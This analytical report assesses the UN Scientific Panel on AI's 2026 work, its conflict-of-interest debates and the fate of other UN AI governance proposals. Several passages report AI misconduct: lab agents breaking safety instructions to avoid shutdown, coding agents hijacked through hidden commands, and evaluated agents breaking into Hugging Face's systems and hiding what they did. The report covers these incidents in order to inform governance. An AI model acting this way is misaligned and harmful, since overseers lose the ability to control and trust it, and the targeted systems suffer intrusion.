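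On concentration of power, the Panel reports that the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025 and China had 15 per cent. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies made 91 per cent of all these models. The Panel therefore defines the "AI divide" as a lack of influence over how the technology develops, as well as a lack of access to it.

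The findings on agents are the most worrying. The Panel writes that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow instructions, and that in laboratory tests some have broken safety instructions to avoid shutdown. Outsiders can also hijack agents by hiding commands in the documents and code they read. Attackers used this method to get widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts.

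The evidence on benefits is more mixed. In a field experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on practice problems than students without AI, and those with a tutor that gave guided hints did 127 per cent better. In a later assessment, the ordinary chatbot's users did worse than students who had never had it, while the hints reduced this harm. In India, AI has helped screen over 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, but patients benefited because a care network already existed to treat them.

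The Panel's comparison of American and Danish workers is weaker than it suggests. American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI have seen employment fall by about 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The Panel takes this difference as evidence that national institutions shape the outcome, but it gives the American figure for a single age group and does not specify a group for the Danish data, so the two may measure different things.

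There are signs of haste too. According to the chapter on the economy, roughly 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The executive summary, which is all that many ministers will read, gives the year as 1945 and does not mention that the figure is American.

### Disagreement and advice

The Panel describes its job as documenting both consensus and disagreement among scientists, but it covers disagreement unevenly. The chapter on the economy sets out forecasts that range from a productivity gain of under 1 per cent over ten years to a tenfold rise in output with collapsing wages, and explains which assumptions account for the differences. A closing section lists questions the Panel cannot yet answer confidently, such as how far AI makes it easier for terrorists to create a pandemic. Elsewhere the text mostly presents a single view. It has no scale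 of confidence terms, so a reader can't easily distinguish a well-established finding from one that rests on a single study.

Members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the report, the same formula the Advisory Body used in 2024. Ressa told governments that 40 people who must agree will move towards the centre, and that the report was therefore "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". So if the report gives a danger little space, the members may have judged the danger small or failed to agree about it.

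Keeping evidence separate from advice was also hard. On 19 June the Group of 77 and China asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". India asked the Panel to avoid policy prescription. Bengio agreed with India, saying recommendations would quickly politicise the Panel. Yet the report says that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, calls a UN platform "one promising option" for talks between developers and governments, and says a global AI fund "may help" poorer countries.

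The Tech Policy Press article *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* treats the fund as the Panel's proposed answer to concentration, and objects that a country can pay for its own data centres and still depend on American chips, cloud services and models. The objection is sound, but the Panel said only that the fund "may help", which is hardly a proposal. This shows why Bengio wanted to keep the Panel out of this area.

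The UN had expected the July document to be the Panel's first annual report, but the Panel called it preliminary. In its press release, the Panel promised a first comprehensive report in 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). According to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page, that report will inform the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. Members also plan briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. The Panel criticises AI companies for neglecting most of the world's languages, but its page offers the full text only in English and French and the executive summary in six languages.

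### The first thematic brief

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Panel's first brief assessed this incident instead of one of the planned subjects. The Panel released the brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. The press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) summarises it.

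Researchers had long argued that people could lose control of an AI system if three conditions coincided: the system has a goal its makers did not intend, it is capable of pursuing that goal, and its surroundings allow it to. Bengio said that all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The Panel found that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. This incident was stopped, but the Panel did not take that as assurance that more capable agents could be stopped. It did not predict a severe loss of control.

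The press release also states that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". One incident cannot support such a broad claim, although the Panel discussed the incident alongside wider research on agents that disobey.

The brief also shows that the Panel reads the ambiguous clause on thematic briefs in resolution 79/325 as allowing them to appear between annual reports. By publishing within months of an incident, the Panel has in practice restored the ad hoc reports on new risks that the Advisory Body wanted. It released the brief as an "advance unedited version", so the speed meant less polish and perhaps less checking.

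### Conflicts of interest

Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in June, Tony Oweke, the former negotiator for developing countries, objected that the Panel lacked rules of procedure and had four members at big American technology firms. Some of those firms have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees, and he doubted that the Panel could shield its experts from such companies.

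Nine days later Ressa answered him by name in the General Assembly. She conceded that the influence of governments and of an industry-funded field was real. The EU had asked how the Panel managed conflicts of interest in practice, and she listed the safeguards: continuing disclosure of interests, confidentiality arrangements, and strict limits on who can attend meetings or see documents. As UN "experts on mission", members have also each promised not to take instructions from any government or other source.

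These measures are sensible, but outsiders have to take them on trust because the preliminary report contains neither rules of procedure nor members' declarations of interest. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) made this their main complaint in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, a week after the report came out. Virginia Dignum had sat on the Advisory Body. She and her co-authors pointed out that the Panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation) without giving amounts or conditions. They stressed that they had no evidence of capture. They asked for published declarations, a standing conflict-of-interest committee with rules on when members must step aside, and pooled funding that nobody could link to particular outputs.

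Their comparison with other bodies helps show which of these requests is most pressing. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps individual disclosures confidential but has a committee review them. The Panel could cite the IPCC to defend confidentiality, but it has not described any such committee.

Some of their other doubts can be answered. They thought it unclear whether governments could filter the Panel's reports or set its agenda, but no government approves the text, and Bengio had explained in June that members chose the themes themselves. They also said the Panel's claims about capabilities rest heavily on evidence from developers or people close to those developers. That is only partly fair. The task-length estimate comes from METR, which does not build the models it tests, but the passage on AI's hacking abilities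 relies largely on Anthropic's account of its own model.

In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), an investigation for the British outlet Byline Times, made the more serious allegation that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two AI companies it has assessed. The UN had already stated that members must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict, and that this helps to keep their advice impartial. A tie to a donor does not show that money changed a finding, and the Panel's most prominent publications are not favorable to OpenAI. Still, if the members' declarations had been published, anyone could have checked the allegation.

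### Priorities and definitions

Tucker and colleagues also argued that the Panel had prioritized frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covered the harms of systems already in use less thoroughly, which matches the research interests of its best-known members. The report only partly supports this criticism. Two of its eight headline findings are mainly about what the most advanced systems can do, and the others cover topics such as market concentration, neglected languages, disinformation and children's rights. The criticism applies more to the Panel's publicity. At the launch, Bengio spoke of catastrophic harm and Ressa of risks to "our species", and the first brief was about loss of control. India had asked in June for equal attention to opportunities and may feel that the Panel has not yet given it.

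*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) found the same bias in the Panel's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives". The EU's AI Act of 2024 omits that phrase but still describes a system that somebody "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The Panel's definition refers to machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and doesn't mention designers or where the objectives come from. Salvaggio fears that laws built on such a definition would lose sight of the people responsible.

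Salvaggio is right about the wording, and laws do adopt definitions from reports. But the Panel was following a trend, since the OECD had dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The report also assigns responsibility elsewhere, as he acknowledges, by identifying design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. He further claims that warnings about existential risk work as free advertising for AI companies, but a definition cannot show the motives behind such warnings or their effects. The Panel could easily meet his main objection in 2027 by adding a clause about who builds and controls these systems.

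### Overlap with the International AI Safety Report

Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report, which began as a British government project. The Panel cites the report's 2026 edition at least seven times, including for the evidence dilemma and for the point that safety assurance depends on developers' goodwill. The Panel's reference list includes that edition twice, under different numbers.

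The UN answers the charge of duplication by saying that the Panel makes continuing assessments, while others produce "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives". That does not describe the International AI Safety Report, which has appeared repeatedly. The Panel's scope and membership are a better defence. The safety report, a British project, concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI, while the Panel also covers farming, schooling, jobs and languages, and the General Assembly appointed its members. Governments that had no part in the safety report have a stronger claim on the Panel's attention.

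The two assessments overlap heavily on advanced AI risks. Bengio's role in both saves effort and makes contradictions less likely, but it also means that when the assessments agree about loss of control, governments should not count that as two independent opinions.

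## The other six recommendations and what became of them

The resolution that created the Panel covered only one of the Advisory Body's other six recommendations, the policy dialogue. The other five depended on UN agencies, standards bodies and donors, and have made less progress.

### The policy dialogue

Governments were already discussing AI at summits, but the group of participants kept changing. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the declaration from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England but not the ministerial statement from Seoul six months later, while Mexico and New Zealand endorsed only the second. The UN AI Advisory Body wanted a stable forum where every state could compare its rules with others' and hear from companies and civil society. The forum would meet twice a year alongside other UN meetings, perhaps concentrating on opportunities at one session and risks at the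 other. It would not try to govern every aspect of AI, which the Advisory Body considered "impossible and undesirable".

Governments could also voluntarily report AI incidents that had stretched or exceeded their ability to respond. The Advisory Body compared this to how states share information on nuclear safety through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and on disease outbreaks through the World Health Organization.

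Under the UN General Assembly's terms, the Global Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. The Panel presents its annual report, ministers speak, and participants discuss topics that two co-chairs choose. The loss of incident-sharing, which the resolution does not mention, matters more than the cut from two meetings a year to one. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in the same summer as the first Dialogue, and the UN had no agreed channel for governments to discuss such an event. Smaller groups have taken up the subject. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing, that incident-sharing was among the main AI topics at the G7 summit in June.

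Negotiators also weakened what the Dialogue would produce. The plan had been for a negotiated declaration, but the resolution requires the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to consult governments and "agree on common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact. Because governments must still agree, a few objectors could delay these understandings, but a list of priorities need not commit anyone to a policy. The first Dialogue had to produce only a summary by its co-chairs.

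### The first session in Geneva

Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia chaired that session on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* puts the number of participants at over 3,000, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), puts it at over 4,200. The Dialogue's clearest achievement so far is bringing in countries that had not joined earlier AI initiatives. Only 75 countries had joined any of the seven initiatives that the Advisory Body examined in 2024, so more than 80 of the 118 that had joined none must have come to Geneva.

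The co-chairs had spent six months consulting and received over 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. Many speeches reflected the governments' priority. The G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and asked that the Dialogue arrange partnerships and technical help as well as discussion. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), China's ambassador wanted the UN to remain the "main channel" for AI governance and stressed capacity-building and digital sovereignty.

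The EU emphasised independent science and warned of a race to the bottom. The United States, which had voted against the Panel's membership in February, sent a White House adviser, who spoke about economic growth and adopting AI. Guterres's four priorities were safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute.

Human rights divided the delegations more than the official record suggests. The co-chairs' summary, as excerpted in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists respect for human rights as one of four areas of "emerging convergence". But *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), in which three legal scholars review the national statements, reports no reference to human rights in those of Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all mentioned human rights law, though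 Uruguay did so only in its own statement and not in the one it delivered for the Group of 77. The scholars see universal access to AI as the one shared theme that could lead to commitments.

Experts convened by Brookings later in July were cautiously positive. Some thought the Geneva Dialogue was the first real chance for governments of the global South to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, campaigners asked for the second Dialogue to include under-represented groups more fully.

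That session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, were appointed on 16 October and will have to find the common understandings. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, had proposed a more ambitious outcome, a global roadmap with priorities in sequence and a process for delivering them.

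### The standards exchange

Technical standards specify how to build, test or describe a system. Between 2018 and mid-2024, the number of AI standards from the main international bodies rose from 3 to 117. These bodies are the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the engineers' association IEEE, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. They had not agreed on definitions of common terms such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency", and few standards covered AI's energy use. Businesses, including small firms in developing countries, told the Advisory Body that inconsistent standards raised their costs.

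The Advisory Body proposed an exchange that would keep a register and debate the quality of existing standards, rather than having the UN write more. Members of the scientific panel would advise on technical questions, and the standards bodies could jointly hold a yearly summit.

ITU, ISO and IEC have built part of the standards exchange themselves. They launched an AI Standards Exchange Database in 2025 and held an international AI standards summit in Seoul that December. A database makes standards easier to find, but it does not settle what "fairness" means or whether a standard is good. Resolution 79/325 gives the Panel no role in standards, so the exchange also lacks the link to the Panel that the Advisory Body wanted.

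Meanwhile, others are still developing their own standards and testing methods. Tanner and colleagues report that European standards bodies have approved a first standard to support the EU's AI Act, and that a Chinese research academy has invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods of testing AI models. Experts at the Brookings meeting thought the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents, which a register could record but not prevent.

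### The capacity network

The Advisory Body expected AI to help rich countries sooner than poor ones. In August 2024 the UN technology envoy's office surveyed over 120 experts from 38 countries about AI's benefits. Forty-six per cent thought AI was likely to have a major positive impact on the Sustainable Development Goals in richer countries within three years, while 21 per cent thought so for poorer countries. Respondents rated poor infrastructure and lack of compute as the most important barriers.

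The proposed network would link UN-affiliated training centres, ideally with one or two in each region. Researchers and social entrepreneurs could use its trainers, data and otherwise idle computers, and test their systems in controlled environments called sandboxes. Officials would learn how to govern AI, and promising individuals would get fellowships at universities or companies. The Advisory Body called the idea a "distributed-CERN", after the European physics laboratory whose members pool money and equipment.

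The follow-up has been looser. In July 2025 the UN Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* invited states to consider creating centres and offering them to a UN-supported network. Guterres named capacity as one of three pillars, alongside policy and science, in his speech launching the Global Dialogue that September.

UN agencies already run their own programmes. ITU has an AI Skills Coalition with 50 partners, for example, and the UN Development Programme assesses countries' readiness for AI. The Secretary-General's report says that this work needs more money and better coordination. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members had no national AI strategy, and among the least developed countries the figure was 84 per cent.

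In Geneva a year later, the Group of 77 and China was still asking for capacity-building to go beyond "isolated training activities". Training courses are the easiest part of the plan to provide. Sharing compute is harder because someone has to give up machine time, and the 2025 report relies on voluntary offers of it.

### The global fund

The fund was meant to "put a floor under the AI divide", so that every country would have at least enough people, data and compute to adapt existing models and train small or medium-sized ones, such as a model that advises farmers in their own language. The Advisory Body considered it unrealistic to give every country the computing power of a leading AI company. An independent board would collect money and gifts in kind from governments, companies and foundations.

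The Advisory Body estimated that the fund would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind contributions from companies. That was less than 1 per cent of estimated private investment in AI in 2023, but far more than comparable UN funds raise. The UN's Joint SDG Fund, which supports all 17 development goals, received $57.7 million in 2023. Private donors had given it only $83,155 since 2017, which suggests that the new fund might struggle to raise the share it expected from companies.

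In the Global Digital Compact, states asked the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options instead of creating the fund. His July 2025 report on these options (A/79/966) sorts countries into five tiers, from tier 0, with almost no AI capacity, to tier 4, whose members develop advanced models. Private investors have little reason to finance tier 0, so the fund would start there. An initial $1 billion to $3 billion would help a group of countries move up to tier 1 over two to four years. That is $250 million to $1.5 billion a year, roughly in line with the Advisory Body's estimate.

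Guterres suggested several ways to raise or stretch the money:

- Large technology platforms could donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of relevant transactions. On $1 trillion of transactions, this would bring in $100 million to $500 million.
- Donors could pledge money over many years, and the fund could borrow against the pledges by selling bonds.
- Creditors could cancel part of a country's debt if it spent an equivalent amount on AI capacity.
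- The fund could release grants in stages as countries met agreed targets.

All of this is voluntary, which is a problem. The report bases the bonds on a vaccine programme in which donor countries made legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years. It bases the transaction donations on a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. A platform that donates a share of its transactions could stop whenever its profits fell, and investors would be reluctant to buy bonds backed by pledges that donors could withdraw.

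The case for a global fund is stronger than the prospects for financing it. An African summit resolved in 2025 to create a $60 billion AI fund, but according to the Secretary-General's report, several such announcements have no clear source of money. Even if that fund covered all of Africa, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might still get nothing from the recent announcements.

Developing countries have kept pressing for the UN's version of the fund. In April 2026 the G77 complained that the outline for the Geneva meeting did not mention it. Three months later, the *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) from South Centre, an intergovernmental body of developing countries, still called for "the establishment of the proposed Global Fund on AI".

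### The data framework

The Advisory Body found that access to AI training data was unequal and poorly governed. About half of the leading health data sets came from a dozen organisations, ten of them in North America. Some companies took whatever data they could find and hid it inside their models, while others signed exclusive contracts that kept competitors from using it.

The Advisory Body wanted a UN agency, such as the UN Commission on International Trade Law, to start work on common definitions, principles and standards for recording where training data comes from. Practical tools would follow one at a time:

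- **Data trusts.** People or organisations pool access to their data, and trustees decide who may use it, on terms that the owners set.
- **Model contracts.** Ready-made agreements let a start-up in one country use data held in another.
- **Marketplaces.** Holders of anonymised data sell or exchange it under agreed rules.

None of this needed to be binding law, and the framework would create no new rights over data.

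The closest UN process is a working group on data governance, which the Global Digital Compact asked the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development to set up. The group covers data and development in general, a much broader subject than AI training data. Resolution 79/325 mentions data only once, when it lists "open data" among the Dialogue's topics.

Developing countries have since emphasised control over their data. The South Centre wants training data treated as a "sovereign resource", so that countries decide how others mine it and receive a share of the profits. The Group of 77 and China proposed exploring "Data for Development", which is milder and combines national capacity with international cooperation. National control need not conflict with the Advisory Body's plan, since a country could set terms for using its data through a trust or a contract. But if many governments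 used that control to keep data within their borders, start-ups in small countries would have even less to train on.

### The AI office

The Advisory Body wanted a small office in the UN Secretariat to link its other proposals. The office would report to the Secretary-General and borrow staff from UN agencies. It would serve the panel, the dialogue, the standards exchange and the capacity network at a lower cost than a separate secretariat for each. It would also design the fund, publish a yearly list of investment priorities and report to states every quarter.

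The UN has no separate office of this kind. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which succeeded the technology envoy's office in January 2025, does part of the job alongside work on digital public infrastructure and open-source software. The office's event page, *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* (2026), lists an "AI Governance for Humanity Lab".

States have not given the office the central role the Advisory Body intended. They were unwilling to name it the Panel's secretariat, although it coordinates that secretariat in practice. For the Geneva meeting, the Group of 77 and China thanked a joint secretariat "led by UNESCO and ITU", with the office in support. The General Assembly also told the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources and mandates", so the office has to rely on agencies with their own priorities.

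ITU showed how independent those agencies remain. In July its secretary-general, Rwanda's president and the chief executive of Salesforce launched an AI for Good Global Commission of about 44 members, including national leaders, technology executives and James Manyika, who had co-chaired the Advisory Body. The commission first met in Geneva the day after the Global Dialogue ended. Its focus on the 2.2 billion people who are still offline is useful, but the commission is also another high-level AI body for the UN to coordinate.

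### Why the report did not propose an AI agency

Guterres had asked the Advisory Body to consider a new international agency, but it decided against recommending one for the time being. Nobody in its consultations had made a convincing case for a body with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. The Advisory Body concentrated instead on what the UN could realistically do within a year.

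The Advisory Body also thought existing agencies were imperfect models. Under the IAEA's bargain, states share the peaceful benefits of nuclear energy and promise not to make weapons. That works partly because nuclear energy depends on specific materials, many of them under state control. AI is harder to define, companies build the most powerful systems, and the Advisory Body expected AI weapons to be cheap to make and easy to hide. The agencies for aviation and shipping deal with technologies whose civilian uses are easy to separate from military ones, which is not true of general-purpose AI.

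The nuclear comparison fits the most advanced models better than this suggests. These models depend on large clusters of specialised chips, and the Panel later reported that the United States and China had 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest known clusters. An inspectorate would therefore have relatively few sites to monitor, but it could achieve little without the consent of both countries.

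The Advisory Body said an agency might become necessary if AI's risks grew more serious and more concentrated. The agency could then set safety standards, investigate incidents, verify that states kept their promises and coordinate emergency responses. The suggested triggers for creating it included the prospect of uncontrollable systems and signs of superintelligence. The Advisory Body warned that a response could come too late if it began only after a threat appeared, and therefore wanted the panel to keep watch.

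Resolution 79/325 does not give the Panel that task. The Panel's September brief on loss of control is directly relevant to the first trigger, since the Advisory Body required only the "prospect" of uncontrollable systems. But nobody is responsible for deciding whether the trigger has been met, and only states could open negotiations.

There is little sign that they will do so soon. The legal scholars writing for EJIL: Talk! found that the Geneva statements contained very little about a forum to stop AI from threatening peace or security. Experts at the Brookings meeting doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much without specific cooperation between the United States and China. China has been building a World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries signed up to in July, but Western countries stayed out and the experts saw no clear commitments in it.

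| Recommendation | Proposal in 2024 | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy dialogue | Two meetings a year, with voluntary sharing of AI incidents | One meeting a year of up to two days; no provision for sharing incidents |
| Standards exchange | A register of definitions and standards, with scientific advice from the panel | A database and a summit organised by standards bodies; no formal role for the Panel |
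| Capacity network | Linked regional centres sharing training, data and compute | An invitation to states to offer centres; separate programmes run by UN agencies |
| Global fund | $350 million to $1 billion a year | A design for an initial $1 billion to $3 billion; the fund was still only a proposal in July 2026 |
| Data framework | Common principles for training data, then trusts, model contracts and marketplaces | A UN working group on data governance in general |
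| AI office | A small office supporting all the other proposals | No separate office; the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies shares the work with UNESCO and ITU |
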